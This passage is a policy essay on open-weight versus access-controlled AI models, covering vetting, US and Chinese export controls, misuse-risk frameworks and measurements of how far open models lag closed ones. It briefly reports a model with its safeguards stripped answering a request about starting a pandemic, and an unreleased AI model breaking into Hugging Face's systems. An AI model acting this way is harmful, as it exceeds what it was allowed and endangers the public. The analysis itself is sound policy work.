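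Vetting also gives developers a lot of influence over who can defend themselves well. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported in June that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview, the model it was sharing through Project Glasswing. By then more than 200 companies and governments had access. OpenAI says it doesn't want to decide centrally who gets to defend themselves and prefers objective criteria such as identity checks, which it plans to automate over time.

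Objective criteria still exclude some legitimate defenders. Anthropic is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers, and it considers whether someone could compel an applicant to hand over access. Organisations that pass these checks can still lose access. After the suspension in June, a group of US organisations regained access to Mythos 5 first, while Anthropic was still negotiating with the US government over access for its partners abroad.

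## The argument that controlled access works only if others also hold back

Vetting users and monitoring their requests protect people only while misusers can't download an equally capable model. Some advocates of controlled access conclude that other developers must hold back too, at least with models above some level of danger. Other observers have given up on restraint. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, discusses a June warning from the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Uren thinks the agencies no longer believe that anyone can keep powerful hacking abilities away from malicious users.

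### One release is enough

Suppose *n* developers can each build a model with a certain dangerous ability, and each has an independent probability *q* of keeping the weights private. Then:

*Chance that nobody publishes = qⁿ*

If ten developers are each 90 per cent likely to withhold their model weights, and each decides independently, the chance that nobody publishes is 35 per cent. A binding promise by one of them never to publish raises that chance only to 39 per cent. If all ten become 99 per cent likely to hold back, it rises to 90 per cent. The figures are invented, but they show why a cautious developer might care more about its rivals' policies than about improving its own.

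Real developers do not decide independently. When one restricts a model, its frustrated customers look elsewhere, which gives rivals a reason to publish their own. But a shared rule or a frightening incident could make many developers hold back together. Chinese companies published most of the strongest open-weight models of 2026, so a single decision by the Chinese government could affect several of these companies.

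In *The Defender's Window*, a blog post of 17 August 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, writes that OpenAI has been limiting its cyber capabilities to trusted defenders, but that other developers have meanwhile published weights for models whose hacking skills trail the best by just a few months. He expected the next such model, due at the end of August, to "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". He linked to GLM-5.3 without naming it, as The Next Web's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI underestimated its own models' cyber skills* points out.

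Brockman asks AI laboratories, security vendors, businesses and software maintainers to share their findings and fixes, but he does not call for limits on other companies' releases. He also lists ten steps for defenders, such as giving the security team an AI agent, clearing the backlog of known flaws and arranging trusted access before an attack. As an example, he had a public OpenAI model check his personal website, where it found 13 problems in about 15 minutes and fixed them over the next hour. He thinks AI may eventually favour defenders, because models could write much safer code and prove mathematically that software is secure.

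Brockman's post therefore supports the lead-time argument. He accepts that another company's release will shorten the time available, and tells defenders to work faster.

### Testing every sufficiently capable model

Dario Amodei asks for more than Brockman does. In late July 2026, American officials were reportedly considering a ban on US companies' use of Chinese open-weight models, and some people accused Anthropic of wanting one. Amodei replied in a statement on Anthropic's website that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and he called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good".

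His main fear is still that an authoritarian government will use superior AI for military dominance or repression. He writes that this danger doesn't depend on whether weights are public, since the most dangerous model may be one that a government trains in secret for its own army. His secondary fear is that people will misuse powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that the models will have serious alignment problems, meaning they pursue aims their developers did not intend. He thinks open-weight models may carry a higher risk of this second kind, because developers can't easily monitor or withdraw them. But he points out that a ban that applies to American businesses would not stop criminals from downloading the same files.

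Amodei instead wants governments to require safety tests for all sufficiently capable models before release, whether open or closed. Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt under the industry proposals he welcomes. He writes that the tests would work only if they were global, so the Chinese government would have to take part. He thinks this may be possible because China also has an interest in preventing AI-assisted biological weapons.

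Biology is also where he disagrees most clearly with the technology companies that had just signed an open letter supporting open weights. He agrees that open-weight models increase competition and give customers more control, but he does not accept that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He worries that attackers have the advantage in biology, because a defence would take years even with an effort like Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that sped Covid-19 vaccines into use.

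Amodei does not say what should happen to a model that fails testing. The developer might retrain it or remove an ability rather than keep the weights private. But a mandatory test has little effect if a developer can fail it and publish anyway, so the proposal probably involves delaying or preventing some releases.

The same test would also be harder for an open-weight model to pass, because its developer can't count on a classifier to block dangerous requests after release. An article in Tech Policy Press argues that the US government's risk review should cover open-weight models, and discusses the objection that testing them is pointless because users can remove their safeguards, sometimes within minutes. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI asked a Chinese model whose safeguards someone had removed how to make poliovirus to start a pandemic, and it answered. Even if the answer was inaccurate,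 the example supports the article's point that the version a criminal uses may differ from the version an evaluator tested.

That is a good reason to test open-weight models with their protections removed, as Bengio and colleagues already want developers to do. If a model fails, its developer has to remove the dangerous ability or withhold the weights, because training the model to refuse more often won't solve the problem.

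Tests can also be wrong. Brockman admits that OpenAI underestimated its own models' real-world hacking abilities before they broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI could at least restrict a hosted model after discovering such a mistake. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington research organisation, argues in *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) that if a dangerous open model passes a badly designed test, it spreads worldwide. A cautious regulator would therefore want a larger safety margin for open weights, which supporters of open models would see as discrimination.

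### What export controls can reach

In June 2026, the United States used an existing law for keeping technology from foreigners to restrict access to hosted models. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, reports that Anthropic received the Commerce Department's letter restricting Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 12 June. The letter covered even foreign nationals living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees.

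According to an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, the order was an "is informed" licence requirement, in which the department tells a company directly that it needs a licence for a particular export. But it was unclear whether Anthropic was exporting anything. When someone in Paris sends a prompt to a server in Virginia and gets an answer, the model's weights stay in Virginia. An article in Tech Policy Press notes that export law traditionally assumes an item crosses a border, whereas here only access to the model's abilities does.

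Publishing a model's weights makes the whole model available abroad, but American export rules have not restricted this. *The Open-Weight Paradox* describes a January 2025 rule that controlled the weights of certain closed models but exempted published weights. In 2026 the government was not enforcing even the controls on closed weights. Tech Policy Press gives a practical reason for the exemption: nobody can contain worldwide distribution once the files are public. As a result, the government could cut off foreigners' access to a service that Anthropic monitored, but had no comparable power over a model that anyone could copy.

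Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the next day, the city government of Rio de Janeiro published a model built on Alibaba's Qwen a day later, and the Japanese company Sakana AI advertised a model "without the risk of export controls". Lawfare describes these announcements as the market's response to American policy and says their timing was not a coincidence.

For GLM-5.2 itself, this is hard to believe. The letter arrived in San Francisco at 5:21 a.m. on 13 June Beijing time, and Z.ai offered the model to its paying subscribers that day. Z.ai can't have trained a new model in a few hours. The order might have affected Z.ai's advertising, which promised "no regional limits", or when the company later published the weights. The order probably also increased interest in a model that was coming anyway. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* describes Silicon Valley figures praising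 GLM-5.2 while the Trump administration was still debating how to let Anthropic's models back on the market, but does not claim that one caused the other.

The episode still illustrates the weakness of restricting one company. Foreign customers lost access to Fable 5 for almost three weeks, during which they could turn to a cheap substitute that no government could switch off. Khawam (2026) concludes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints, because developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights.

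Advanced chips are the obvious chokepoint, because a developer needs them before it has any weights to publish. Amodei defended chip controls after the release of DeepSeek-R1 and still wants them, along with action against smuggling and industrial-scale distillation. He thinks this would indirectly reduce misuse by slowing the training of models beyond the reach of American law. A Commerce Department rule issued in November 2026, which CNAS (2026) analysed later that month, targets Chinese companies' remote access to computing power, not published weights.

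But a shortage of chips also gives Chinese companies such as Moonshot a reason to publish their models' weights, so that other firms can serve the customers they can't. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, likewise see China's support for open weights as partly a way to offset its lack of computing power. Chip controls may therefore delay a Chinese model but make its developer more likely to publish it. Just Security argues that export controls can gain time but are unlikely to succeed when developers in many countries share and adapt models. The time gained may still be enough for a defender who needs seven more months.

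Governments have also tried to restrict Chinese AI by limiting the apps that offer it. In 2025 Germany's data protection authority asked Apple and Google to remove DeepSeek's app because it sent users' data to China, and Australia barred the app from government devices. The Atlantic Council notes that these measures don't affect someone who runs an open model on their own hardware, which sends nothing to China. The measures may protect privacy, but they don't stop a criminal from getting the model.

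### Whether China will restrict open releases

If Beijing told Chinese companies to keep their most dangerous models private, much of the supply of powerful open-weight models would stop. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, has no doubt that Beijing could do this. He infers that officials did not regard the risks of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 as unacceptable.

They had good reasons to allow the releases. Open models have put Chinese technology into products around the world, attracted talent and investment to start-ups, and undercut American companies' prices. In July 2026 President Xi Jinping called for openness in AI, which many observers took as an endorsement of open weights. Webster points out that Xi asked for security and controllability in the same speech. The government gives development and security equal emphasis, and Webster thought in August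 that it had not decided how to balance them.

Webster considers it unlikely that open models will help dissidents and prompt the Communist Party to act, though many outsiders expect this. Anyone trying to reach many people online in China has to get past identity checks and surveillance, with or without AI, and the most capable models can need millions of dollars' worth of hardware.

He considers a cyber threat a more plausible trigger. A Chinese model that let criminals damage Chinese systems, or that caused a disaster abroad, could change officials' minds. But China already considers itself very vulnerable to American hackers, and an attacker needs skill and computing power as well as a model, so it is hard to say which new ability would make officials feel much less safe. A laboratory demonstration that a model can help create a pathogen might also persuade them, although they could respond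 by removing dangerous material from training data while leaving the weights public.

Trailing the United States also gives China time to respond to new risks. Webster cites a Silicon Valley consensus that the leading Chinese open models are about six months behind. If advanced AI causes a new kind of harm, American companies will probably encounter it first, and Beijing can then block the next Chinese release. This plan depends on American companies noticing and disclosing such harms. It also wouldn't prevent a danger that appears first in a Chinese model, such as an unexpected ability brought out by further training.

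The Chinese government has since moved towards controls. In July Reuters reported that officials had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their most advanced models, and CNAS notes that the options included barring public release. In August Cheung and Wang described an emerging system in which companies would release basic models freely, submit frontier models to a security review and keep the most sensitive ones inside China. In October Fedasiuk (2026) wrote in *The Looming Closure of China's AI Frontier* that the country's most powerful models were unlikely to remain freely downloadable.

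On 16 October China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that one aim was to prevent misuse, including by systems that can write and modify malicious software on their own. The draft would ban exports of technology for generating malicious code and restrict exports of technology for discovering vulnerabilities, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026). It would also ban exports of the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026).

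The draft's restrictions do not cover access through APIs, websites and apps, so foreigners could use a restricted Chinese model as a service while the model itself stayed under Chinese control. This is structured access with a government setting the limits. It is the reverse of the American order in June, which cut off the service.

The draft's effect on open weights is less clear. The controls would not cover technology that is already public, so GLM-5.3 would stay available. The ministry also promised simplified licensing for exports of open-source technology, which suggests that a company might need permission to publish a new model with restricted abilities. The ministry took comments on the draft until 15 November. The draft is consistent with Webster's earlier prediction that any limits might come later than outsiders expected and in a different form. Z.ai's decision to delay GLM-5.3's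 weights shows that a Chinese company can choose to wait without being ordered to.

China also has not agreed to coordinate its releases with anyone. In September, it and the United States set up a dialogue and a channel for reporting advanced AI incidents to each other. These could help the two governments agree on tests, but the October draft is a national measure, and Beijing can loosen it whenever the advantages of openness seem greater. Companies in other countries could also still publish open weights.

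### Countries and firms that want their own copy

The June order gave foreign governments and businesses a practical reason to oppose limits on open weights. They had built on a hosted American model and lost access to it because of a letter to its developer. Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026) covered a CNAS event that month where the policy analyst Saif Khan said more countries were calling for AI sovereignty, meaning control over the AI they depend on. He expected much of the world to prefer Chinese open-weight models to American frontier models, at least on the margin.

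The French open-source consultancy inno3 argues that a truly public model is in principle outside American export rules and so protects its users from sudden political decisions. The firm has a commercial interest in this conclusion, but Anthropic's foreign customers had just seen the risk it describes. Some American agencies want the same protection. The Atlantic Council mentions a service from the software company Palantir and the chipmaker Nvidia that runs open-weight models in environments the agencies control and lets them keep the resulting weights.

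Another article in Lawfare warns that free weights can create a new dependency, as did the subsidised equipment Chinese companies used to build telephone networks in poorer countries. Ethiopia needed years, and a second Chinese supplier, to regain some bargaining power over its network. The weights are of little use without chips, cloud services and software, which the same companies may sell.

The comparison is only partly right, because moving a copy of a model to another supplier's hardware is much easier than moving a telephone network. But owning a copy does not entitle anyone to the next version. If Alibaba stops publishing Qwen, Rio de Janeiro can keep running its model, but its engineers would have to improve an ageing model themselves or find another to build on. CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, published in October, considers what the Chinese draft could mean for AI sovereignty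 and describes it as a potential shift in Beijing's long support for open weights. Countries that turned to Chinese models to escape decisions made in Washington could end up depending on the Chinese government to allow the release of new versions.

This weakens the claim that open weights make a country independent, but it doesn't make hosted models safer to rely on. A government asked to support limits on open weights would reasonably want guaranteed continued access to hosted models, and after June an American company can't credibly promise that on its own.

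Governments might accept a narrow limit more easily. A health ministry needs a model that can read medical records, and it loses little if that model can't help design a pathogen. Hacking skills are harder to give up, because the ministry's own security staff need them. A limit on those skills would make the staff depend on a foreign company's trusted access programme, and they could lose that access during an attack.

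## The case against the revised arguments

Governments that want their own copy of a model mostly object to how a restriction would affect them. Other defenders of open weights argue that nobody has shown how much danger open weights add, and that restrictions create dangers of their own.

### What evidence of danger should contain

Kapoor and colleagues made a careful version of this argument in February 2024, tracing the benefits and risks of open models to the same properties. Because a developer can't control how people change an open model, criminals can remove its safeguards and teams abroad can improve it in their own languages. Some research needs this freedom. One group used a model without safety filters to simulate human behaviour, including toxic speech that most closed models would have suppressed. And when a company retires a closed model, nobody can repeat the experiments that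 relied on it.

The benefits of open weights have limits. Developers of open models rarely see how people use them, so they lack feedback that helps developers of closed models improve theirs. Some research needs the training data as well as the weights. Open weights also do little to reduce the dominance of the few companies that lead the AI chip market.

For the risks, Kapoor and colleagues set out six steps that any claim about misuse should go through. One of their worked examples is the use of AI to search software for flaws automatically:

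1. *Identify the threat.* The attackers range from lone hackers to state agencies, and the analysis should say which of them it means and what resources they have.
2. *Describe the risk without open models.* Attackers already had fuzzers, which feed a program unusual inputs until it fails, and Metasploit, a free tool for testing break-ins. They also need only one flaw, while defenders have to worry about all of them.
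3. *Describe the existing defences.* Organisations layer their security so that one flaw doesn't expose everything, search their own code, and pay outsiders who report bugs.
4. *Look for evidence of marginal risk.* Kapoor and colleagues knew of no case in which malicious users had succeeded at this with an open model. They also doubted that the host of a closed model could reliably tell a criminal's search for flaws from an honest one.
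5. *Ask how easily defenders can respond.* Language models can extend the reach of fuzzers and watch running systems for signs of attack, and defenders have better access to their own systems than attackers do.
6. *State the assumptions.* The analysis assumes that defenders will keep having the better tools and will invest in using them, and that stronger models won't sharply change the balance.

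They concluded that open models added little risk of this kind in 2024, but substantial risk of sexual images made of real people without their consent. Someone can fine-tune an open image model on one person's face, and other people can then use the result on a laptop or phone without any skill. A host could block such requests. In the talk *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, the researcher Stephen Casper cites the Internet Watch Foundation as saying that people who make child abuse images prefer open models because they can work offline, where nobody moderates them.

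Kapoor and colleagues then checked seven published studies of misuse against the six steps and found six of the studies incomplete. Four offered no evidence on marginal risk, including the paper by Seger and colleagues, which Kapoor and colleagues assessed on cybersecurity. They add that an incomplete study may still be right, but it can't show by itself that open models have made society less safe.

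Two of the steps look different in 2026. Z.ai and Anthropic have both warned about GLM-5.3's hacking ability, but the fourth step concerns what attackers gained from the model. The sixth step depends on defenders having better tools than attackers, which trusted access programmes are supposed to ensure. The programmer antirez, who created the Redis database, thinks the programmes leave many defenders with worse tools. In his view, open-source maintainers outside the programmes miss bugs they could otherwise find, while well-placed people can use frontier models or train open ones for the job.

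Advocates of restriction can also object that evidence of what criminals gained from a model comes only after its release, which can't be reversed. Kapoor and colleagues accept that their framework is not a complete guide to release decisions, because it doesn't weigh benefits against risks and can't cover dangers that nobody has thought of. Experiments like RAND's partly solve this timing problem, since evaluators can run them before a release. It is reasonable to expect such an experiment from anyone who says a model is too dangerous to publish.

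### Openness as a defence

An open letter of 24 July 2026, which Microsoft organised, argues for open weights on security grounds. According to Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, 235 companies signed it. They argue that attackers will use advanced AI anyway, so defenders need models of comparable ability to detect and simulate attacks. They add that closed models can fail in ways outsiders can't detect, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure.

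Andrew Ng made a similar case that month in *When Guardrails Go Wrong*, after Hugging Face had turned to GLM-5.2 to investigate its break-in. Ng would still have models refuse clearly criminal requests and requests for detailed directions on harming people. He otherwise compares a model to a hammer, which can be made only so safe and whose effect depends mostly on who uses it. He believes openness makes the technology safer by exposing it to scrutiny.

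The comparison to a hammer fits a downloaded model well but a hosted one badly, because a host can watch what its customers do and a hammer's maker can't. In the Hugging Face case, a company with skilled staff and its own hardware defended itself better with open weights, but nobody knows how many attackers gained as much from the same model.

Besides doubting that broad access favours defenders, Amodei rejected the letter's claim that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop. Anthropic holds that testing, rather than assumption, should decide whether open models carry more risk. By that standard, critics would need the kind of evidence that Kapoor and colleagues ask of advocates. But testing what a model can do won't show whether defenders or attackers will use it more.

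### Who decides what a model may do

Elizabeth Seger considers concern about concentrated power the clearest argument for open models, and the launch of Claude Fable 5 gave critics an example. The service told users when it passed a suspicious request to a weaker model, but it switched silently if the request looked like an attempt at distillation. The Stimson Center reports that this shocked AI researchers, who saw it as misleading and as an attempt to hamstring open-source work. Anthropic apologised and made the switch visible on 11 June, two days after the launch.

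Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, argues that the reversal matters less than Anthropic's assumption that the original decision was its to make. Konwinski thinks a company that controls access to the frontier can begin to see itself as governing the technology as well as building it. The blogger Scott Alexander, who is neutral on the policy, writes in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* that only open weights can make an AI truly the user's property. If AI becomes central to the economy, he thinks this could determine whether people are "free yeomen" or "corporate serfs".

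Shevlane's old reply, that a private copy gives its owner freedom but no say over how others use the model, still applies. Advocates of a threshold can add that people can own a very capable model that does not help design pathogens.

That second reply may not last, because Amodei's praise covers only open-weight models without dangerous capabilities, and Alexander points out that the industry expects open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year. If coding and hacking skills keep rising together, a fixed threshold will eventually cover every open model good enough to compete with the closed ones, unless developers learn to separate the two skills. This is the point behind the headline of Techdirt's *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (2026), which goes on to say that the company just wants to ban everything that makes them good.

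### Leaving the field to Chinese models

Many American supporters of open weights are less worried about misuse than about whose models the world will use. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, signed the July letter, according to *Anthropic Never Advocated For Ban on Open-Weights Models* (2026). The letter, published in Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, argues that American leadership depends on a strong open ecosystem that reaches every sector rather than on a single frontier model. Techdirt compares open models to Linux, the free operating system on which much of the internet runs. If a generation of developers builds on Kimi or Qwen, those models become the infrastructure for what comes next, and American restrictions would help bring this about. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) also warns that rules penalising open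 models would hand leadership in them to other countries.

Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, argues on safety grounds that the United States should keep releasing open-weight models. Hedlin grants that open weights pose special safety problems, but argues that if the United States withdraws, people will download Chinese models that may be more dangerous. The United States hosts an estimated 75 per cent of the world's computing capacity and leads in safety research, so Hedlin thinks it is well placed to develop methods for removing dangerous abilities and to spread those methods through its own releases. He compares this to the United States sharing nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union. He also thinks Beijing would take American proposals for safety standards more seriously if American companies had strong open models that would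 be subject to those standards.

Hedlin wants the federal government to get such models by promising tens of billions of dollars to American developers and paying only when they deliver open-weight models that meet set criteria for performance and safety.

This is a convincing argument against a ban in one country, and Amodei agrees that such a ban would not stop criminals. Few people publicly defend one. Alexander knows of no AI safety organisation that focuses on opposing open weights, and says most have stayed quietly neutral. But the argument gives little reason to publish any particular dangerous model. Criminals can use weights from any country, so an American model with strong hacking capabilities would add to the supply just as a Chinese one does. Hedlin's plan avoids this only if the safety criteria are strict and the new safeguards work. China's draft export controls of October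 2026 also make the forecast less certain, since Beijing may restrict some of the models that were expected to dominate the field.

### What an attacker needs besides the weights

In April 2026, days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Lambert argued in Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* that critics of open weights were treating a download as if it were a working weapon. He wrote that an attacker would need the weights, a harness (the software that gives a model tools and lets it act), and enough computing power to run it all. Lambert guessed that a model the size of Mythos might need around a hundred Nvidia H100 chips, at about $10,000 a day, but warned readers not to rely on the exact figures. He concluded that such a model would give the best attackers better tools without "handing a nuke to every teenager connected to the internet".

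This argument works well for teenagers but less well for organised crime. The US Justice Department says that the hacking group Scattered Spider took part in more than 100 intrusions that brought in over $100 million in ransoms, or roughly $1 million per intrusion (Uren, *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, 2026). At Lambert's price, a month of computing would cost $300,000, less than a third of the average ransom per intrusion. Saxe also thought that GLM-5.2, a much smaller model, could do useful work for attackers on eight high-end chips. Harnesses are an even lower barrier, because some, such as Ng's OpenWorker, are free to download.

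Lambert's position is also closer to the lead-time argument than the title of his piece suggests. He calls the 6 to 18 months between a closed model's new ability and its open equivalent a "total blessing", because it lets people watch the frontier while a useful open ecosystem survives. He accepts that hacking may prove to be a red line beyond which releasing weights is morally grey, though in April he thought it was too soon to say so.

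The Wilson Center's *The Paramount Importance of Open Models for American AI* lists hands-on expertise, laboratories, materials, equipment and the screening of DNA orders among the hard constraints on making biological weapons. Downloading a model's weights doesn't by itself remove these constraints. Amodei fears that sufficiently capable models will weaken them by showing someone how to make a pandemic virus from widely available materials. A model can't supply a laboratory, but it might supply some of the expertise by correcting a novice's mistakes at each step. Measuring how much it would help requires experiments with real laboratory work, not just tests that ask the model questions.

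### The models outsiders cannot use

Some critics think the dispute is about the wrong models. In *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem*, danielms (2026) argues that the biggest current danger is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build stronger successors until nobody can contain them. danielms thinks current open-weight models can't do this because they aren't capable enough and the work needs far more computing power than smaller laboratories have, while the leading companies' unreleased models are much further ahead. danielms therefore wants governments to stop frontier development, which doesn't require banning open weights. The author discloses working at a company that serves open-weight models.

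The break-in at Hugging Face supports part of this, since one of the models responsible was an unreleased model that OpenAI was testing. In *If it's not safe for the public*, Brinton proposes that companies use only publicly released models for their own research. Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, would bar a company from using a model to build a successor until the public had been able to use it for at least 90 days. A company that considered a model too dangerous for customers would then have to stop using it to develop the next one.

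Neither rule requires anyone to publish weights. A company could satisfy both by offering the model through an API, so these proposals object to secrecy but are compatible with structured access. Advocates can also answer danielms that a larger danger inside the laboratories doesn't eliminate the smaller one outside them. The two concerns compete for political attention more than they conflict, because a government could supervise internal models and still restrict the release of a few very dangerous ones.

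### Moved goalposts and interested parties

The critics also question the good faith of those who argue for restriction. Lambert recalls that people called open models extremely dangerous when OpenAI withheld GPT-2 in 2019 and again when it released GPT-4 in 2023, and that the alarm passed both times. Advocates of restriction have since shifted their concern from spam to pathogens and hacking, and their aim from prevention to delay and monitoring. The leading companies make money by keeping their best models private, and throughout these changes they have kept concluding that they should do so.

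A company that keeps the same conclusion every time its reasons change invites the suspicion that it chose the conclusion first, even though honest people also give up claims that no longer hold. The advocates can show that they didn't invent the later reasons in response to events, because buying time, monitoring and revocation were all part of the case by 2022.

Some evidence suggests private commercial pressure. Uren cites an anonymous Axios source close to the Trump administration who said that leading laboratories or their allies lobby for a ban on open-weight models every three to five months. The source named no company. OpenAI and Google joined the July letter only after people noticed their absence, according to Techdirt, and Anthropic never joined.

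Critics also distrust the milder proposal of mandatory testing. Iaso (2026), in *Anthropic posted cringe on main*, calls it functionally a ban that would confine progress to big companies, and complains that Anthropic never explained what the tests would involve. Iaso runs a small Qwen model at home to summarise chat messages, and values being able to set its rules. The exemption Amodei supports for less capable models would probably cover that model, but it would not cover a start-up that trained a model as strong as Kimi K3. The law firm Mishcon de Reya finds Anthropic's security argument sound in principle, but notes that a rich laboratory can absorb the cost of testing more easily than a small open-source team.

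Dean Ball's warning that open weights could lead to "full AI communism" is more plainly a commercial argument, because it concerns who will pay for frontier research. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) answers that free models are little threat if customers keep paying for the best ones, and that if customers switch, the best models were not worth the price. This is fair as long as the developers of free models pay the full cost of building them. If they rely heavily on distillation, as some American officials allege, the closed laboratories are paying part of that cost.

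Supporters of open models also have interests at stake. Artzi (2026), in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, observes that Nvidia benefits when many companies train and run models and none is strong enough to design its own chips. Hugging Face's business is a platform for sharing models. Academics, including Artzi, need open models for their research. The Little Tech Association represents start-ups that build on open models, and its director said that a ban would be "an existential threat to hundreds of companies". Artzi, a Cornell professor who discloses a job at Google DeepMind, thinks interests on all sides have kept the debate shallow but still considers the security concerns valid.

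A motive doesn't show which side is right, but it is a reason to check someone's evidence, especially evidence that only they hold, such as Anthropic's counts of the accounts it has banned. It is also a reason to give extra weight to concessions that go against a party's own interest. Thinking Machines publishes open-weight models, yet its *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) accepts that they carry real misuse risks and that release is irreversible, and favours releasing them in stages. Amodei opposes a ban that he says would have protected American AI companies from competition.

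Predictions that people made before they knew the outcome are a better way to tell an honest update from an attempt to save a conclusion. *Publication decisions for large language models* predicted that some developer would probably stay close to the frontier and want to share what it built. Several Chinese companies have since done roughly that. Anyone who took the forecast seriously had reason to expect that the original case for structured access would weaken, and to prepare a narrower one.

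Advocates of the later arguments should make predictions too. Someone who proposes a threshold should say what harm will follow, and by when, if a model above it becomes public. Someone who defends a delay should say how many systems defenders will have fixed by the time it ends. Someone who relies on monitoring should expect a good share of misusers to stay on hosted models even after an equally capable open model appears. If the prediction fails, an honest advocate raises the threshold, shortens the delay or publishes the model. Switching to another argument for the same conclusion would support the critics' case.

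In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander recommends that people who fear open weights state their honest prediction and then not fight for a ban. He predicts that criminals will use open models to do billions of dollars of damage and that governments will then panic and ban them, long before the internet collapses. He would be shocked if supporters of open weights avoided even a small disaster. He also expects a small biological attack to serve as a warning before a much larger one, because AI should double the effect of an attack before it multiplies it a thousandfold. But he admits that such attacks are so rare, and AI is improving so fast, that there may be no small one first.

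In October 2026 Lambert tried to hold critics of openness to their prediction that open-weight models would cripple the world's digital infrastructure. Supporters of openness should make a comparable commitment. Lambert came close to one in April, when he asked whether open models were keeping up in hacking and how much Project Glasswing had helped defenders. If the models were keeping up and the help was weak, he wanted people to consider monitoring those abilities in open models and, if necessary, regulating them.

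## How far behind open-weight models are, and what sets the distance

Lambert's question about whether open models are keeping up matters to every version of the case for structured access, because their lag behind closed models affects how long defenders have to prepare and how many misusers a host can still monitor. Published estimates of the lag range from about two months to about a year, largely because researchers measure it differently.

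### How to measure a lag

Researchers usually measure the lag by finding when a closed model first matched an open-weight model's score on a benchmark, a standard set of test problems. For example, OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 reached several of the same scores on 20 January 2025, so the lag on those tests was 4.3 months. *How far behind are open models?* (2026), by the team that runs a coding benchmark called WeirdML, applies this method to 17 benchmarks. On most of them, the team set a threshold at every 5 per cent and measured the time from when the first closed model crossed it to when the first open model did.

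Those 4.3 months could count as the gap in September 2024, when o1-preview appeared, or in January 2025, when R1 caught up. The team uses the later date, so its results measure the age of the closed models that today's best open models match. Defenders would rather know how long today's best closed model will keep its lead, but nobody can measure that until an open model catches up. If closed models have just pulled further ahead, the figures don't show it yet.

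Epoch AI, a non-profit that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model then available and found the latest date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. The average lag was four months. Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch counted an open model as level if it came out ahead in at least 5 per cent of resampled versions of the data. When Epoch instead required the open model to have the higher score, the lag grew to six months.

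The gap averaged 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. According to Epoch AI, the best score on the index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that rate 8 points take about seven months. The lag on this index can therefore be four, six or seven months, depending on how strictly one defines catching up.

### The estimates

Epoch AI's earlier estimate of the lag was much longer. In 2024, Time magazine reported Epoch's finding that open models trailed by about a year, and that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B had taken about 16 months to match GPT-4. A year later, Epoch rated the same Llama model level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best closed model at the time. These results conflict less than they seem to because, as Cloutier and colleagues point out, OpenAI spent much of that period making GPT-4 cheaper and faster rather than smarter. That slowdown left a model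 that matched GPT-4 with less to catch up on.

Two government bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), run their own tests. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* and CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) used different tests of hacking skill, but both found that GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which is four months older. AISI found a longer lag on simulated attacks.

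Other estimates use different sets of tests. *How far behind is open-source AI?* tracks a composite score from the firm Artificial Analysis. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses an Epoch index that covers only hacking skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a test of visual reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture.

| Published | Comparison | Domain | Lag |
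|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Epoch's finding, reported by Time | General | About 12 months |
| October 2025 | Epoch AI: index average since January 2023 | General | About 3 months |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI: index average since January 2026 | General | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| 2026 | *How far behind are open models?*: thresholds on 17 benchmarks | General | 4–6 months on public tests, 8–10 on private ones |
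| 2026 | *How far behind is open-source AI?*: GLM-5.2 against GPT-5.4 | General | 3.4 months |
| July 2026 | AISI: models of January to September 2025 | Hacking | 6–10 months |
| July 2026 | AISI: GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | Hacking | 4–7 months |
| July 2026 | CAISI: GLM-5.2 against the closest closed model | General; hacking | 6 months; 4 months |
| August 2026 | Cloutier and colleagues: time to pass Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 | Coding and other agent work | 4.8 and 6 months |
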